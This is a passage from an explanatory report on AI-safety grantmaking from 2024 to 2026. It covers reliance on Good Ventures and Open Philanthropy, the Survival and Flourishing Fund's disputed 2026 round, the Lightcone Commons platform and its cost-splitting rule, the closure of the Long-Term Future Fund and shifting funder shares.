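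A donor also needs to know why Good Ventures declined to fund a project. Todd's longer list of underfunded work included groups that Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its bar, and that judgment is evidence against funding them. Suppose a rejected project is half as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant if it was rejected on merit, and twice as good if it was rejected for other reasons. A donor who picks among such projects at random will do better on average than that marginal grant only if fewer than two thirds of the rejections were on merit. If the projects rejected for other reasons are only 1.5 times as good, the limit is one half. An Open Philanthropy staff member said that most of the outside guesses they had heard about its reasons were wrong, so the share rejected on merit is hard to estimate. The same person thought that right-of-centre AI policy lacked promising projects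 rather than money. Habryka disagreed, and suspected that Open Philanthropy never met most of the people who could do such work.

The case for small donors is stronger where Open Philanthropy lacked time rather than interest. Todd thought it could easily miss individuals, urgent requests and new organisations needing less than $250,000. A donor who knows a capable researcher can fund a few months' work without needing better judgement than a staff of specialists, but someone without such contacts has no obvious advantage.

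Todd also wrote that even groups Good Ventures was willing to fund often got 80 per cent of their money from one donor, but did not name the groups or say how many there were. The figure is at least plausible as an average. If Good Ventures supplied 60 per cent of the field's money, and a quarter of the field's money went to groups it would not fund, its share among the rest would be 80 per cent. But individual groups' shares could vary widely around that average, as they did at EA Funds, where Open Philanthropy's share of one fund had been about twice its share of the other. In a debate over *Funding diversification for mid large EA organizations*, one commenter thought that people overstated Open Philanthropy's share outside community building because they forgot donors with no ties to effective altruism.

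### What can go wrong with a single funder

A sudden loss of income is the easiest danger to document. Lightcone had to shrink by more than half, although FTX's collapse and the legal costs that followed also contributed. Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost support for its work on invertebrates and wild animals and believed it had also lost significant funding for digital sentience. Berger called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk".

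One evaluator can also misjudge a whole line of work, and the best evidence comes from Open Philanthropy. It committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, a pace Berger (2025) called too slow in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*. Open Philanthropy had searched for a senior outside hire without success, and disappointment with earlier grants had kept it from noticing how much more useful the research was becoming as AI models improved. Work on protecting AI models from theft had lacked a clear owner for years. Open Philanthropy was later glad that the independent AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making technical grants in the meantime.

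Extra donors do not necessarily reduce reliance on one adviser's judgment. If ten new donors all follow the same adviser's recommendations, a grantee is safer against any one of them leaving, but a project the adviser has misjudged still gets no money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Recommenders did provide a separate set of opinions, but the fund's income was no more secure, since Tallinn was again the only funder in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

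It is much harder to tell how many people kept quiet for fear of offending their funder. Moskovitz conceded that his decisions had a "chilling effect", but he was accepting Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, which he trusted more than his own. Habryka's best guess was that publicly criticising Moskovitz could cost a group money. But an Open Philanthropy staff member said that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways. Both can be true, because people can disagree with Open Philanthropy about AI risk without criticising Moskovitz. Public criticism is also a poor measure of how free people feel to speak. Habryka was among the most outspoken critics, but Lightcone had already lost its funding, so it had less to fear than groups that were still funded.

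### New donors and target shares

Open Philanthropy responded by looking for other donors. They provided about 15 per cent of the money it raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger. That figure covers all its causes, including a $104 million multi-year fund against lead poisoning, so it doesn't show how much they gave to AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that by October 2025 the organisation was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and claims that it could typically offer them grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. That range is higher than Todd's estimate, but Open Philanthropy gave it in an appeal to people giving at least $250,000 a year and published no calculation to support it.

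Open Philanthropy mostly advised these donors separately instead of pooling their money. A conservative policy group benefits from having identifiable conservative funders, and a European group from European ones. The donors made their own decisions and turned down most of its suggestions. For example, Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reports that both Longview and Coefficient Giving had evaluated the research group and were recommending it to donors in their networks. This gave Forethought more possible sources of income and a second adviser's opinion.

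Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees also wanted to get only a minority of their money from any single source. Open Philanthropy pointed out that such a target can act as an unofficial donation match, because each dollar from another donor lets the grantee accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. The match is exactly one dollar if the limit is 50 per cent of the grantee's funding, and about 67 cents if it is 40 per cent.

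Whether Good Ventures uses that room depends on what else limits its grant. Suppose a group has a budget of $4 million, will take at most half its money from Good Ventures, and receives a new gift of $200,000.

| What limits Good Ventures' grant | Other donors, before → after | Good Ventures, before → after | Added to the group's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 per cent limit | $1.5m → $1.7m | $1.5m → $1.7m | $400,000 |
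| It thinks the group merits only $1m | $1.5m → $1.7m | $1.0m → $1.0m | $200,000 |
| The budget is already full | $2.0m → $2.2m | $2.0m → $1.8m | $0 |

Only the top row shows a match. In the bottom row, the new gift just saves Good Ventures money, which is funging again. A donor who knows only the target share cannot tell which case applies, and has to ask how much Good Ventures would give without the limit. If Good Ventures' total budget is fixed, even a true match may take money from other good projects, as with the LTFF's match in 2023. Open Philanthropy also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches, which at least had explicit terms.

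Target shares did not help groups that Good Ventures would not fund at all. Lightcone, for example, got no extra money from Good Ventures, however many other donors it found.

### The partial reversal

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding some of the work it had ruled out. It would now consider work on digital minds and the moral status of AI, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, and a couple of smaller areas such as research on humanity's long-run strategy. For the time being, it would judge all of these case by case except the work on digital minds. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, since it could already take many such projects to other donors. Its appeal for more funders, published the next day, still gave conservative policy groups as an example of work that might not suit Good Ventures.

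The announcement did not mention the rationality community. Lightcone Infrastructure was soon asking the public for donations again.

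## Shared funding rounds and the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, 2026

A year later, Dustin Moskovitz was funding Lightcone again. He joined Jaan Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 Main Round, whose largest award, $3.68 million, went to Lightcone. Moskovitz supplied $3.01 million of that award.

### Two funders in one round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published its recommendations on 30 September 2026. It recommended 115 grants totalling $63.13 million, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). (Manifund runs a website where donors can fund AI safety projects directly.) The total was more than twice the top of the SFF's estimated range of $14–28 million. The SFF often exceeds its estimates, and in early 2023 it gave out $21 million after forecasting $10 million.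 Tallinn had paid for the whole 2025 round, which recommended $34.33 million, so his contribution barely changed and the growth came from Moskovitz.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists rounds with more than one funder going back to 2020, although Manifund calls this one the first. Jed McCaleb gave about $250,000 in each of four rounds in 2020 and 2021, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from AI, gave about $1.5 million in late 2023. Before Moskovitz, no other funder had given nearly as much as Tallinn.

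The SFF lists Moskovitz himself as the second funder, rather than Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. Neither the SFF nor Manifund explains why he joined or whether this money is separate from what he gives through Coefficient Giving.

Moskovitz contributed to 70 of the grants, and Tallinn paid for the other 45 alone.

| Grantee | Tallinn | Tallinn, if matched | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $178,000 | $493,000 | $3,011,000 |
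| Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour | $482,000 | – | $1,360,000 |
| PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to AI development | $1,017,000 | – | $480,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $254,000 | – | $785,000 |
| METR, which tests what AI models can do | $775,000 | $1,426,000 | – |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | $552,000 | $274,000 | – |
| AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress | $1,305,000 | – | – |

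The "if matched" column shows matching pledges, which the SFF introduced in 2025. Tallinn pays them only if the grantee raises money elsewhere. They account for about $9.0 million of his $34.10 million and none of Moskovitz's share. If no grantee raised money elsewhere, Moskovitz would be the larger funder of the round, with $29.0 million to Tallinn's $25.1 million. METR has the most at stake because nearly two thirds of its award is a matching pledge.

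Good Ventures had dropped both Lightcone and the Foundation for American Innovation in 2024. But the Center for Applied Rationality, which comes from the same community as Lightcone, got $5,000 from Tallinn and nothing from Moskovitz. When Moskovitz did not contribute to a grant, the Recommenders he relied on may have had other priorities, or he may have adjusted their choices himself, but the published amounts do not show which.

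The SFF had expected its Freedom Track to give out $2–4 million, but the track gave out $31.22 million, about half the total. The Main Track gave out $13.49 million and the Fairness Track $8.02 million. Manifund attributes the remaining $10.40 million to a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose name suggests that it averages the human recommenders' views. If so, about a sixth of the money was allocated by averaging, although the S-Process was meant to let one enthusiastic recommender fund a project that the others thought worthless.

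### Trouble inside the round

Applications closed on 22 April, and applicants waited more than five months for an answer. On 9 September Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that operates the rounds, admitted that the process had caused "confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC had also declined to handle some grants that Recommenders wanted to make. It said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI.

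SFC invited nine outside organisations to give opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grant proposals. It later said that this panel was only advisory, and that its own earlier messages had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto grants. SFC has named four of the nine: the Center for AI Safety, Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the research group FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All of these except the Berkeley centre received awards in the same round, worth roughly $0.5 million to $1 million each. Their role was awkward, even if only advisory, because they were competing for the same money.

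The list of grants changed after its publication too. On 3 October the SFF withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, over public statements that it called contrary to its values. Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant.

Some of the Recommenders were unhappy well before September. One of the six in the Main Track, whom a colleague calls Zach, published *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026) during the round. The SFF had told Recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but Zach found that the compulsory tasks alone took much longer. In one of them, Recommenders had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and score each from 0 to 4, or about 20 seconds per application. Zach did not recall reading any application in full, because they were so long, and wrote that Recommenders often worked from AI summaries.

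Zach also doubted that the numbers Recommenders entered always matched what they believed. One experienced Recommender had drawn marginal value functions in which no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and raised the limit for some applicants after Zach objected. Another Recommender, who thought this might refer to them, said the figures had made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism. Zach suspected that several people had left the settings for matching pledges at their default values, which would mean that nobody had chosen the numbers behind some of the $9.0 million in pledges. Zach also thought Recommenders paid too little attention to how soon applicants would run out of money and to whether a grant would merely replace money from Good Ventures.

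SFC disputed some of the details. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but form an opinion on only 50. The bug that had made the skimming task impossible to finish affected three proposals, and SFC fixed it within a day of hearing about it. Some urgent applicants did not have to wait until September, because the volunteers who make Speculation Grants had approved more than $8 million in April and May. There are now about 40 of these volunteers, with about $20 million between them. SFC worried that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, but accepted that its software did not always meet the standard it wanted.

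Zvi Mowshowitz, a Recommender in four SFF rounds, thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid but remained positive about the SFF overall. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he wrote that the 2026 round had better tools and much better projects to fund than earlier ones, but that nobody could keep track of more than 200 applications at once. Zach still guessed that the grants would achieve more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. Both Recommenders had hopes for a new platform from Oliver Habryka, though Mowshowitz was about to become one of its paid evaluators.

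### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched that platform, Lightcone Commons, in July 2026. It uses a version of the S-Process and is open to donors who think they may well give at least $50,000 in a round. As in the SFF's rounds, evaluators rank projects and funders decide whose judgment to trust. Funders can also put projects directly on their own lists. When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round.

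Suppose Ines has $6 million to give and entrusts all of it to one evaluator, while Karl has $2 million and picks projects himself. Ines's evaluator would fund a research institute up to $400,000, and Karl would fund it up to $600,000. They share the first $400,000 three to one, so Ines pays $300,000 and Karl $100,000. Karl pays the last $200,000 alone. The institute gets $600,000, half from each of them.

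This removes much of the giver's dilemma, because neither Ines nor Karl has to guess what the other will do or negotiate over each grant. Karl could still save money by pretending not to care about the institute. Ines would then pay $400,000 and Karl nothing, and the institute would be $200,000 worse off. Mowshowitz concedes that people can game the system a little but thinks it would be obvious if they did. By default, funders and evaluators can see one another's rankings. If one funder changes plans, the others can respond, and the round ends only when all of them have approved their final grants. Lightcone bars anyone who then fails to pay within two months.

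Splitting costs in proportion to what each donor brings to the round also partly addresses the old objection that an even split ignores how much richer one donor is. But a richer donor may bring less. At the launch, Tallinn planned to put in $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million. On those figures, Tallinn would pay two thirds of the cost of anything they both wanted equally, although Moskovitz gives away far more overall.

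Tallinn's $10 million was conditional on others giving another $10 million. Besides Moskovitz, the tentative list had two anonymous donors, with at least $3 million and $2 million, and about $2 million each from the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which the LTFF's managers had spun off in 2023. Two smaller donors, Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller, offered about $300,000 between them. These sums come to a little over $24 million, about three fifths of it from Tallinn and Moskovitz. By November Lightcone expected the first round to grant about $45 million. Its website no longer mentioned the anonymous donors and listed amounts only for the two funds, so it is unclear who supplied the other $20 million or so.

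Lightcone had confirmed fifteen evaluators by then, including Habryka, Mowshowitz and Caleb Parikh of the LTFF. Several had also worked for the SFF. Nate Soares was a Recommender in its 2025 round, according to the SFF, and the blogger Scott Alexander had announced in *Open Thread 428* that he would help evaluate its 2026 grants. Evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money given on their advice, and Lightcone takes another 3 per cent, with discounts for large donors. This gives evaluators a financial reason to win funders' trust, much as the Future Fund's regrantors had a reason to make more grants.

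The new platform avoids two of the SFF's problems. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their own field, and neither they nor the funders can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Lightcone can refuse to process a payment, but the donor can still send the money directly.

One of Mowshowitz's readers wondered why Lightcone, which always seemed close to bankruptcy, should coordinate other people's giving. The SFF's award has since made Lightcone more financially secure, as it would cover about a year of spending at the 2024 level. Through the award, Tallinn and Moskovitz are supporting the platform's operator as well as giving through the platform.

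Lightcone had promised recommendations by about 23 October but had not published a list of grants by 1 November. That day, Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, said the funders had awarded it $275,000. A second round was due to close in mid-December, and Lightcone hoped to move to monthly rounds.

### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF put money into Lightcone's first round because the fund was closing. Parikh and the other managers had decided to step back, and EA Funds shut the fund in August 2026. Parikh thought the fund's record reflected the judgment of particular people, and that a new team should earn its own reputation rather than take over the LTFF's name.

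Parikh had several reasons for leaving. When the LTFF opened in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 several funders were making large numbers of small ones. The fund's managers worked part-time and thought their other work mattered more. Parikh most liked grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, but these often carried legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Parikh had begun to choose which grants to consider partly by what the charity could handle. Parikh thought this caution was reasonable for the charity but did not want to keep working that way.

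The LTFF had shrunk before it closed. Manifund estimates that the fund gave roughly $5–6 million a year through 2024, though it gave more in some years. It had once made 100 to 200 grants a year, but in 2025 it made 20, totaling $1.2 million. The managers did not blame the loss of Open Philanthropy's money. The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed, three times what it had given in 2025, so a lack of money was probably not the main reason.

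About $2.8 million of that balance was for people who had already applied, mostly through Lightcone Commons, which waived its fees. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, a new fund at EA Funds. It takes over the LTFF's work of giving early money to individuals, new organisations and new projects at existing ones, usually between $10,000 and $150,000. It covers technical AI safety, AI governance and, to a small extent, subjects such as digital minds. Unlike the LTFF, it will not fund work on pandemics or nuclear weapons unless AI is involved.

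The new fund has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. The LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they funded, and Parikh still doubts that full-time grantmaking leaves enough room to develop deep views about the field. But the part-timers had struggled for years to answer applicants quickly. It is too early to compare the two approaches. The Transformative AI Fund had published no grants by 1 November, and its stated response time of six to eight weeks was no better than the LTFF's 2023 average of 54 days.

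Many people who would once have applied to the LTFF can now apply to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. By 1 November it had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, mostly small sums for projects and larger ones for people changing careers. Coefficient Giving had given BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and in September it handed its own career-change grants over to BlueDot. BlueDot chooses the recipients, but much of the money for small AI safety grants again comes from Coefficient Giving, which EA Funds separated from in 2023.

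### Coefficient Giving's share of the money

Manifund's estimates suggest that the field will depend less on Coefficient Giving in 2026 than it did in 2025. The funders Manifund lists gave about $566 million in 2025, of which $409 million, or 72 per cent, came from Coefficient Giving. For 2026 Manifund expects about $1.85 billion in total, with $1 billion, or 54 per cent, from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's spending would more than double, but the other funders' combined giving would grow faster, from $157 million to $852 million.

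That fall depends on some uncertain figures. The $1 billion covers all of Coefficient Giving's work on catastrophic risks, including pandemics. Manifund expects the biggest new funder, the OpenAI Foundation, to give $250 million. The foundation is a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, and by November it had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

| How to count 2026 | Coefficient Giving | All listed funders | Share |
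|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures | $1,000m | $1,852m | 54% |
| Leaving out the OpenAI Foundation | $1,000m | $1,602m | 62% |
| If a quarter of Coefficient Giving's money goes to other risks | $750m | $1,602m | 47% |

Other entries are uncertain too. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy comes from a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Manifund also counts some money twice, such as the LTFF's contribution to Lightcone Commons, though it does not think this changes the overall picture. The 2025 figure comes from Coefficient Giving's public database, which omits some grants and includes some that are not about AI.

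Coefficient Giving's share also differs from Moskovitz's, because Coefficient Giving advises other donors and he now gives elsewhere. If his $29 million for the SFF and $5 million for Lightcone Commons are separate from Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, adding them would raise the share from 54 per cent to about 56.

More donors would not protect the field if they all lost money at the same time. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Manifund founder Austin Chen tells other grantmakers he suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have a lot of their wealth tied up in AI. The OpenAI Foundation is even more exposed, and so are the AI company employees whom many grantmakers expect to become the next big donors. One person who commented on Chen's questions thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI companies had collapsed.
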